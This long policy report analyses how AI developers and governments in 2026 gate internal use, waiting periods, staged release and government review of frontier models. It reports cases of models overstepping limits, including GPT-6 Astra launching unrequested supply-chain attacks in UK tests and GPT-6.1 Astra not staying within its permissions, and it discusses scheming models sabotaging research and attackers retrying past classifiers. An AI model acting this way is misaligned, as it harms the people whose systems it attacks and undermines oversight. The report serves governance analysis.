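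The proposed federal act has the widest gap in covering internal use. It would have evaluators test for scheming and loss of control, but the government could enforce it only against systems that companies release externally. A company whose model failed the evaluation badly could keep using it internally without penalty. Officials could demand a company's code and weights, but they would first have to identify the company.

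All four also struggle with how quickly an internal system can change. A model that could only read code on Monday might have permission to start training runs on Tuesday. Its weights would be the same, but it could do much more harm, and the change might not appear in a quarterly summary for weeks. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where government inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

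### A third gate

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test a model for scheming before using it internally, and give access only to employees who need it. One body would decide on internal deployment, and a technical team would monitor it. Before internal use began, the company would give selected staff and government agencies a description of the model's abilities and safeguards. It would also prepare emergency plans with the government. They suggest that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return for this information.

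Since the danger depends so much on access, it makes sense to approve a model for a particular set of permissions. For example, a company might let a model read code after a short review but require another review before the model could start training runs. What a model can access is already a factor in OpenAI's three-stage review, described in the previous section.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both limited internal access to their models. OpenAI paused internal access to a model designed to work as an agent for long periods, and its September halt later covered internal use of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and Sambad English reports that the company limited the model's use while testing continued. A company can therefore keep studying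 a model without opening it to all its staff. In each case, though, the company decided for itself how much access was safe.

### When one model helps build the next

Internal use is hardest to regulate when the work is AI research. If a model writes the training code for its successor or chooses which experiments to run, the company is using one model while developing another. By the time the company applies for permission to train the successor, the older model may have done much of the design work and helped write the application.

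In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that showing this requires evidence from inside the companies. Three months later, Anthropic published its own measure, which uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

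By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work measured had reached AL5.

The rise is too large to dismiss as noise, but the exact figures deserve caution. Anthropic took them from internal records such as Slack messages, which may not show who made the important decisions, and used its own models to do the rating. Whether a model is collaborating or leading is partly a matter of judgement. The measure also counts how much of the work Claude leads but not how much that work matters, so a person might still choose the few ideas on which everything else depends.

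The share of work that Claude leads also does not measure speed. If Claude completed its 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, all the work would take 74% as long, a speedup of about 1.35 times. METR found a larger effect, estimating that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. This suggests that Claude also speeds up much of the work that people still lead, although benchmark scores are not the same as research output.

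Employees who used the most capable internal model reported a much bigger gain, saying they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. They may have overestimated, or other parts of the research may have held them back. METR (2026) had already criticised this kind of evidence in May, when it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the size of Anthropic's staff survey and the framing of its questions, and said Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would speed up research substantially before being able to automate it fully. A company can therefore be far from AL5 and still be developing models much faster than regulators expect.

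Outsiders had little chance of seeing this for themselves. METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to publish.

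### Waiting periods

On 30 November, Anthropic said it would try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. It can use the model for safety research immediately. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

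The wait limits how often each model can speed up work on the next. This can happen at most 26 times a year with a 14-day wait, six times with a 60-day wait and four times with a 90-day wait. Training time lowers these limits further. If each generation needed three weeks of pretraining, as the example model does, there could be about 17 generations a year with no wait, ten with Anthropic's 14-day wait, and three or four with the legal wait of 60 or 90 days. A model that needed only post-training could follow more quickly, so the wait would make more difference.

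The three recent Anthropic models that METR described give a more realistic test. They finished training roughly one or two months apart. Anthropic's 14-day wait would have shortened the time each model could help develop its successor, but each could still have helped with much of the work. The legal wait of 90 days could have prevented that help. It would have kept the July model out of capability research until the end of September at the earliest, by which time the next model had finished training and the third was finished or nearly finished.

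Either wait would delay the company's research by less than its full length, because the company could keep using its older models. If the new model did research twice as fast as the old one, the old model would do seven days' worth of the new one's work in 14 days, so the company would lose only a week. With a 90-day wait, it would lose 45 days, slightly more than the six-week delay to pretraining that Amodei called "very substantial". The company would lose this time again with each new frontier model it built.

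### What could a company learn in time?

A two-week wait could be long enough to observe some rare behaviour. At August's rate, Anthropic's agents make about 450 million decisions in 14 days. In a sample week in July, about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research and development went to safety work. If the new model took over all the safety work, and decisions were split in proportion to computing power, it would make about 54 million decisions during the wait. A behaviour that occurred once in 10 million decisions would appear about five times.

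But the monitor would have to recognise the behaviour, and people would have to investigate it. At 50 cases a week, reviewers would look at about 100 cases during a 14-day wait and 430 to 640 during the proposed legal waiting period. Anthropic could train or hire more reviewers, which might help as much as waiting longer.

Some problems take time to appear, however many people are watching. A 14-day wait, for example, would end before a model could finish a month-long research project. A model might also behave well in safety work but sabotage research on its successor, and this would not show up while the company keeps it away from that research. To test for this, the company could have the model repeat old capability projects in a sandbox, where its results would not affect the next model.

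The exemption for safety research has a clear benefit, since it puts the most capable model to work on safety first. But it also gives an untested model the role of safety researcher, and Stix and colleagues worried about a scheming AI taking that role. The boundary between safety and capability research may also be hard to enforce, because a tool that explains why a model makes mistakes could make its successor safer, more capable or both. Anthropic could reduce both problems by having people check the new model's safety work and by keeping that work out of capability research until the wait was over.

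### Who could check compliance?

If a company's software logs every agent's actions, an inspector should be able to do a basic check by comparing the date a model finished training with the date it first worked on capability research. But a company could technically comply by using a checkpoint before training had formally ended. It could also decide that a new model did not "advance the frontier", or classify a capability project as safety work. A law would need to cover checkpoints and define these terms, or the company would be judging its own compliance.

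An inspector would also need to be inside the company. Under SB 53, a 14-day wait could start and finish before the next quarterly summary reached the state. The embedded evaluators now starting work at Anthropic are better placed, though thezvi says companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. METR's review of Anthropic's research, which included access to internal data and staff interviews, took about 11 weeks. A review that long would fit within a 90-day wait, but not a 60-day or 14-day one.

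Even a well-informed evaluator may be unable to share the evidence. Anthropic removed many details from METR's report. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research would undermine a rule meant to slow it. A government inspector could see such details in confidence. For the public, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose standard measures of how far companies have automated their research, including their spending on computing and other capital. They also want to know whether automation helps capabilities more than safety, which a single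 figure for how much work AI leads cannot show.

### Objections from both sides

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects to the power this would give regulators. He complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who would hold a "kill switch" over it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also fears that established companies would write rules that only they could afford to follow. His first point has some merit, since a qualified agency could extend the proposed wait. Without a deadline or a standard of proof, repeated extensions could turn it into a ban. His second point is weaker for this rule, because most start-ups do not train frontier models, and a company trying to catch up would have to wait only once its model advanced the frontier.

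Critics who worry more about safety doubt that such measures go far enough. thezvi doubts that risk reports and audits would have "teeth", and that doubt applies equally to Anthropic's 14-day wait. The wait ends automatically, so if the tests go badly, someone still has to decide to keep the model out of research. The legal version comes closer to requiring approval because an agency could extend the wait, and it would come closer still if regulators could also block internal use, as Amodei proposes.

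Others doubt Anthropic's motives. In June, when the company suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call to slow down was genuine. Anthropic has since delayed a training run and adopted a wait that no law requires, which is some evidence against his view. But if the wait delays each model by only about a week, it is a small sacrifice for a company whose models are improving nearly twice as fast as before.

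Anthropic also has a reason to keep its voluntary wait short, because its competitors have made no matching promise. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. A federal law would impose the same wait on Google but not on Chinese developers, which Amodei says are rarely more than six to 12 months behind. If the wait delayed each generation of American models by 45 days, four generations would shorten that lead by six months, unless Chinese developers also slowed down.

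## Release review and staged access

After a developer has tested a model and started using it internally, it still has to decide whether to let outsiders use it. It can widen access in stages, from a few testers to the public, and can withhold particular functions. In 2026 the US government also began to take part in these decisions, though no law clearly gave it that power.

### What a release review examines

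By this stage reviewers can test the finished model together with its safeguards. These include refusals the developer has trained into the model and misuse classifiers, which are programs that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Reviewers need to know the model's capabilities, meaning what a determined user could get it to do, and testers often switch off the safeguards to find out. Reviewers also need to know how the model behaves, since it might attack a computer system without being asked.

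The risk also depends on who will use the model and in what form. A bank's security team is less likely to misuse it than an anonymous customer, and a model that can run programs can do more damage than one that only answers questions.

The number of attacks a classifier misses depends on who can use the model, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the public sends a model 100 million requests a day, and one in 100,000 is an attempt at a cyberattack. A classifier that catches 95% of these will miss 50 a day. If it also blocks 0.1% of innocent requests, that is about 100,000 a day, or more than 100 for every attack it stops. Suppose instead that the developer admits only 100 vetted organisations, which send a million requests a day, one of them malicious. The same classifier would miss an average of one attack every 20 days.

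Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 40%. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can suspend an account after a few blocked requests, although the attacker may open another.

Vetting users gives much less protection against a model that misbehaves on its own, because an honest customer can set off the harm by accident.

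### From a few testers to open weights

Staged release of language models began with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, spam and abuse, so it withheld the full model of 1.5 billion parameters and published the weights of a 124-million-parameter version instead. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases, it looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers.

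In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People in a Cornell University survey had rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already available, so releasing the full model added little to the risk of people believing generated text. Waiting had also become less useful because two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy of the full model in August, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. The lack of strong evidence of misuse doesn't show whether the delay was unnecessary or gave people time to prepare.

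Each step of the GPT-2 release was permanent because OpenAI published the weights every time. OpenAI limited the danger by starting with weaker models. Developers today more often keep one model on their own servers and gradually let more people use it, which makes most of the steps reversible.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can withdraw | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected testers | A few named people or firms | All further access | What the testers learned |
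| Trusted organisations | Dozens or hundreds of vetted users | Access for one organisation or all of them | Results already obtained, such as details of software flaws |
| General access through the developer's servers | Anyone who signs up | The whole model or particular functions | Harm already done, and saved outputs |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Only the official download | Every existing copy |

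Withdrawing access becomes more disruptive at each stage of release, even while it remains technically possible. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that universities, health systems and banks now build on frontier models, and that Anthropic's customers had no warning before its models went offline in June.

A trial with trusted users that produces no serious failures is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose the 100 organisations send 30 million requests over 30 days without a serious failure. The developer can then be 95% confident that such failures occur less than once in 10 million requests. At the public's 100 million requests a day, that rate would still allow up to ten failures a day. The public will also make requests that the organisations never thought of. A developer can reduce this problem by adding intermediate steps,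 such as admitting a million customers before everyone else.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not offer the model to the public. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

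The same ability helps attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. Giving defenders early access helps most when they can repair flaws quickly, and their advantage ends when another developer releases an equally capable model. Some of the organisations without early access may also run the most vulnerable systems.

Anthropic had limited access voluntarily and then wanted to admit more companies. The White House refused and Anthropic complied, according to thezvi in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. thezvi doubts that the government had a legal right to refuse. The European Union had been pressing Anthropic to admit important European firms, and thezvi wonders whether officials were worried about security or wanted to punish the Europeans, but has no evidence of their motive.

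Anthropic gave up public sales of a model that few others could match, which shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a finished product it has paid for. But partners and Anthropic's own staff could still use the model, and the restraint was fairly short. By June Anthropic had put a later model, Fable 5, on general release. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by the former White House adviser Dean Ball, describes Fable's guardrails as "extremely constrained" in some respects. Ball disagreed with some of them but thought it prudent to begin cautiously.

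### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with some of its functions restricted. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. Only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, and said paying ChatGPT users and software customers would get it over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI planned to expand access through a programme called Daybreak, with less restrictive cyber safeguards.

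Most customers can benefit from a model released this way, but the safeguards restrict its dangerous abilities without removing them. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). It did so by tampering with software that other systems relied on. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

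The public version runs with the classifiers on, so these figures don't show how often it would attack anyone. They are more worrying for the trusted organisations that get fewer restrictions, because vetting a security firm for good intentions can't establish that the model will stay within the firm's instructions. The institute published the result 25 days after the rollout began, though OpenAI may have known of it earlier.

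OpenAI could sell most of what it had built, so refusing to release one function put little of its investment at risk. The decision is therefore weak evidence that a company would shelve a whole model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI came closer to a full refusal with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, and on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release. OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

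The problem arose from what the model did with ordinary requests, so admitting only trusted customers or using a classifier to detect malicious requests would not have solved it. OpenAI would have needed much tighter limits on the systems the model could reach, which would have made it considerably less useful as an agent.

OpenAI did not lose everything it had spent on the shelved model, because it kept the base model and hoped to give it more reinforcement learning. If the developer of the example model discarded the results of reinforcement learning and went back to the base model, it would lose about 8% of the computation it had paid for. OpenAI's actual share may be higher, but a refusal would still put much less money at stake than the whole model cost.

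Going back to the base model works only if the fault comes from post-training. If the base model had learned something dangerous during pretraining, more post-training might hide the problem without removing it, and the developer would have to consider abandoning the base model, which is the larger investment. OpenAI did not face that choice. It also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and was under unusual scrutiny after its second halt to training. The case shows that a developer can refuse to release a trained model, but not whether one would do so if the model were its only competitive product.

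### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. He said this was because the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to CyberScoop. A classifier adequate for an earlier model may be too weak for a more capable one, because each misuse request it misses can do more harm.

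This pause is separate from the six-week delay to pretraining, though Nolan (2026) treats them as one in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The pause allows time to improve classifiers before the models are released, and the delay allows time to improve security and alignment before the training run.

The pause held back particular models without interrupting Anthropic's business, because the company kept updating Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could also afford to wait, having raised $81 billion in its stock market listing 11 days earlier, though its new shareholders may want faster launches.

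A release pause does little to slow the development of more capable models. Training and research can continue while a finished model is held back, and the pause may free some chips that would otherwise serve customers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that even delaying pretraining by six weeks, with other research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The estimate comes from a forecasting model with many uncertain assumptions, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

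### What a delay costs

Ball argues that developers recover much of the cost of training in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. Each week of review therefore shortens the most profitable period.

The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of when a longer review is worthwhile. Suppose all the benefit of a safe model arrives evenly over six months and the review takes 30 days. The delay loses about 16% of the benefit. Safe models that pass the test contribute 3.6, so the loss is about 0.6, a third of the project's total value of 1.8. Each extra percentage point in the catch rate adds 0.08, so the longer review would be worthwhile only if it raised the catch rate from 90% to a little over 97%.

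If a dangerous release caused damage worth 400 instead of 40, an improvement of less than one point would be enough to justify a long review. The case for a long review therefore depends on how much harm it might prevent. A developer can reduce the cost by letting reviewers work while it finishes other preparations, or by selling the model to trusted organisations during the review.

Ball also objects that developers can't perfect their safeguards in private. They need many real users to discover which harmless requests the safeguards block and which attacks they miss. Trusted access gives some of that experience, but trusted users seldom try to break the rules.

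### Legal duties at release

Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice, a developer whose model poses systemic risk prepares a Safety and Security Model Report before placing the model on the market. The report describes how the model behaves, sets out the risks, tests and safeguards, and explains why the developer thinks release is acceptable. The developer must give the European Commission's AI Office access to the report by launch, although in some cases it may send an interim version and complete the full one within 15 business days.

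The developer does not have to wait for a reply, so it could submit the report and launch the model on the same day. The AI Office might then find a serious mistake only after people had begun to use the model. The Commission could still recall a model hosted on the developer's servers, but a recall would do little about published weights.

California's SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. In it, large developers must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. China comes closer to requiring approval. Companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities, and in practice regulators test many models before the public can use them.

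### Executive Order 14409

The United States had no comparable federal law in 2026 and relied mainly on Executive Order 14409, the June order on voluntary review. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, President Trump had been due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

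The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects military systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

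- ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access

Under the order, the 30 days for government review come before the model reaches trusted organisations, though news reports often describe them as the 30 days before public release. Public release could come much later, as the order sets no limit on the time between the two. It also doesn't specify what happens if the government still has concerns on the thirtieth day. Because the scheme is voluntary, the developer is formally free to go ahead.

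The test also covers only part of what a release review should examine. GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was unauthorised behaviour, which a measure of cyber capability might not reveal. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (June 2026) reported that Amodei wanted the order to go further and require tests for biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research as well as cybersecurity. According to The Decoder, he compared these tests to the technical inspections that aircraft must pass.

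The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other weaknesses. A major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find a problem. Government systems holding sensitive details about the most capable models would also become a new target for spies. Participation might still help protect hospitals, banks and utilities, if the government passed on what it learned in time for them to act.

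Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework was ready by its 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In October, Conner listed basic questions that still had no public answer, including which models the framework covers and whether companies that join can share their models with foreign governments.

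### The interventions of June 2026

Before the framework existed, the government had intervened in two releases. The Commerce Department's order barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on export controls. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even if that person is in the United States. A company that sells access online can't easily verify every customer's nationality, which may be why Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. De Mooy puts the shutdown at 19 days, so the models would have returned around the start of July.

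This order was a much stronger measure than a voluntary review, because it removed models already on general release, and did so within days. It also showed the limits of a tool designed for exports. Although aimed at foreigners, it cut off American hospitals and banks too, which security fears about foreign users presumably did not justify.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 through a gentler process, a limited preview that lasted about 12 days before the government consented to a broad launch. No published order required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. De Mooy suggests that developers probably decided resisting would be worse for them than complying.

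Both restrictions had ended by the autumn. The public knows roughly how long they lasted and which models they affected, but not what evidence persuaded officials to intervene, what the companies changed, if anything, or why the government was then satisfied. Without those details, the public can't tell whether the delays prevented any harm. Ball wrote during the GPT-5.6 preview that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. The administration consented less than two weeks later, but it could have done so without a consistent standard.

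The public has also lost one source of information. The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had agreements to test models from the main US developers. A few days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, according to De Mooy. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent head. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), which relied on two former government officials.

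### Political discretion and unclear criteria

A government that can delay a release without giving reasons can use that power to reward friends and punish critics. Even without open threats, a company that expects to need a favourable decision soon may avoid criticising officials. thezvi reports that the policy analyst Neil Chilson thinks informal restrictions can be worse than formal ones because they favour companies with good connections.

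The choice of trusted organisations creates a similar problem. De Mooy says about 100 organisations had approved access by August, under unpublished criteria. An approved company can repair its software and build new products before its competitors have seen the model. Researchers and small firms have little chance of negotiating a place on the list. Ball fears that restricting powerful AI to a small group, including the government, would concentrate power among people who already have a lot of it.

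Supporters of review can answer the broader complaint by pointing out that someone has to decide whether a dangerous model may go on sale, and that leaving the decision to its developer does not remove discretion or self-interest. If the government can block releases, Amodei wants it to follow a well-defined administrative process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that any process could avoid contested judgements, given how little anyone knows about measuring these risks, but would still rather have the government decide than let companies judge their own products. Ball and thezvi also accept that the dangers are real, but object mainly to how the administration has acted.

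Secrecy is also partly justified. A published test could help a developer train its model to pass, and a list of the cyberattacks that most worry the NSA would help attackers. But these risks do not explain why the whole framework has to be secret. De Mooy points to export rules for encryption and computer hardware, under which the government published the technical thresholds but classified its assessment methods. Companies could tell whether they needed permission without learning how officials would test their products.

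She proposes that officials similarly publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, so that a developer can predict before a training run ends whether its model will need one. The review would have a maximum length, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Officials would choose from a fixed set of outcomes, such as release with conditions, limited deployment or a short delay to gather evidence, and would explain the choice in writing. The developer could appeal to another authority, and the public would see annual figures on the number of models reviewed and the results.

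Automatic release is the riskiest part of this proposal, because an understaffed reviewer might let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline. The Commerce Department's centre has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At the $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the whole budget would rent 10,000 chips for about ten days and leave nothing for salaries. The NSA has far greater resources, but its expertise is in security rather than the full range of AI risks. A deadline would be safer if the law let the reviewing agency extend it once, for a stated reason, and gave the agency enough money to finish on time.

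### Does the First Amendment protect a release?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, where officials stop people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. A rule that requires permission to release a model may look like a prior restraint.

The First Amendment gives software some protection. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a mathematician to get an export licence before publishing his encryption program's source code. The case is a close parallel but not a binding precedent, because the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules. Another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because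 programmers use it to exchange ideas.

The main reply is that the government may regulate what software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban targeted the program's function. A rule against releasing models that can break into computer networks could be defended in a similar way. A rule against models that express particular political opinions would be harder to defend.

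The form of release may also affect whether the law treats it as speech. Publishing weights resembles publishing source code, although people can't read a file of a trillion numbers as they can read a program. Selling access through a server looks more like providing a service, but much of the output is text, and users may have a right to receive information. The law on this is unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal judge declined at an early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

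The government could also argue that Executive Order 14409 restrains nobody because it is voluntary. *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) weakens that argument. A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. It had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court held that the notices amounted to unlawful censorship because distributors reasonably treated them as orders. A developer asked to delay a release could make a similar claim if it could show that officials had threatened to use export controls, but it would have to sue a government whose goodwill it needed for its next model.

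Even if a court decided that releasing a model was speech, some form of review might still be constitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state could require films to be submitted to a censor before showing only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to stop a film, and carried the burden of proof there. A law for AI models could include the same protections. An order to stop training might be easier to defend than an order to stop publication, since the developer is not yet trying to communicate with the public.

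## Who holds each decision

A government or a company can have one body approve both training and release, give each decision to a different body, or supervise the developer as a whole instead of ruling on each model. In all three, the outcome depends on who can start a review, who sees the evidence, who can refuse approval, who can appeal, and what happens if nobody rules in time.

### The Deployment Safety Board

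OpenAI and Microsoft created the clearest real example of a split. Microsoft supplied the computing power for OpenAI's models and built them into products such as Bing, so either company could release the same model to the public. Microsoft (2023) told the UK's AI Safety Summit that the two companies had set up the procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release or its use in a later product. For the review, staff from both companies documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks.

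The board had no vote on whether OpenAI should train a model. OpenAI told the same summit that the board dealt with deployment, not earlier decisions about a model's scale or capability. Neither company mentioned an appeal or a deadline, but since the board had to approve a release, a model presumably had to wait for its ruling. Microsoft then did its own review of the finished product and any safeguards Microsoft had added.

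According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was the first model to qualify for review. OpenAI described the tests before release but not the board's reasoning. Outside testers found that GPT-4 could sometimes save several hours of research on weapons-related topics, though access to it was not enough to build a weapon. It was poor at writing programs to exploit software flaws. The Alignment Research Center, a safety group, found early versions ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources. OpenAI trained the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests and released it in March 2023. OpenAI said it learned valuable lessons from the review but did not say what they were.

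### The test in India

Microsoft probably tested GPT-4 on the public in India before the board had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, made the first detailed allegation in June 2024, in a New York Times article republished by NZ Herald. He said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

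Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw disputed this at the time. He said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first product based on GPT-4 in early 2023. The second claim is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft had told the UK summit eight months before Shaw's statement, that the joint board's procedures dated from 2021. In February 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". That does not rule out a switch to GPT-4 two years later.

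In May 2026, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026). Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company to set a strong precedent while the stakes were low. TechCrunch also lists the deployment among the red flags that led OpenAI's nonprofit board to briefly dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

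Kokotajlo's knowledge was second-hand, and neither company has published the records that could prove what the board approved. But Campbell's testimony supports his account, and the reported concern among OpenAI's directors makes a misunderstanding less likely.

The board depended on the companies to bring models to it. OpenAI said it gave the weights of its most powerful models only to Microsoft, but having the weights let Microsoft run a model without asking the board. A release board could guard against this by keeping a register of every copy and requiring its own authorisation before a server makes a new model available to the public. It would also need to penalise companies that released a model without authorisation, since Microsoft faced no penalty if Kokotajlo is right.

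### OpenAI's chain of authority

Inside OpenAI, one chain of people handles both training and release. Under the plan of December 2023, a Safety Advisory Group reviewed all risk reports and sent them to company leadership and the board at the same time, so managers could not delay or soften what the directors saw. ETV Bharat reported that leadership made the decision and the board could reverse it. The advisory group had less independence because, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, the chief executive appointed its members for one-year terms and could override them.

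In May 2024, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on risk. OpenAI was already training a successor to GPT-4, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*, so the committee could not object before that run began. OpenAI (2025) described the committee's role as overseeing major model releases.

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Delaware's attorney general cleared the change on terms that placed the committee within the foundation's board. The committee can require extra safeguards and halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. It also oversees development, but its stated power to halt work covers releases, not training runs. It might be able to stop a run indirectly by demanding safeguards the company does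 not yet have, though managers could dispute whether its authority extends that far.

At OpenAI, any senior leader who reviews the safety case for a reinforcement learning run can veto the run. The worked example from earlier in this report concerns release, but it gives a rough idea of what individual vetoes add. Suppose each of three leaders would catch 60% of dangerous models and wrongly block 10% of safe ones. The project's expected value is −0.6 if one leader decides alone and about +0.1 if two of the three must agree to block a model. If any one of them can block it, the value rises to +1.4, even though the group then stops 27% of safe models.

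This gain depends on the leaders making different mistakes. If all three rely on the same team's summary, they may miss the same problem, and the value falls back towards −0.6. The dissent report that OpenAI requires for each run should help, because it gives them a second account of the evidence.

A team that is refused approval can presumably improve its safety case and reapply. It is less clear what safety staff can do if they think leadership has approved a dangerous run. OpenAI said in 2024 that employees could use an anonymous hotline, but Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns outside the company.

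### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

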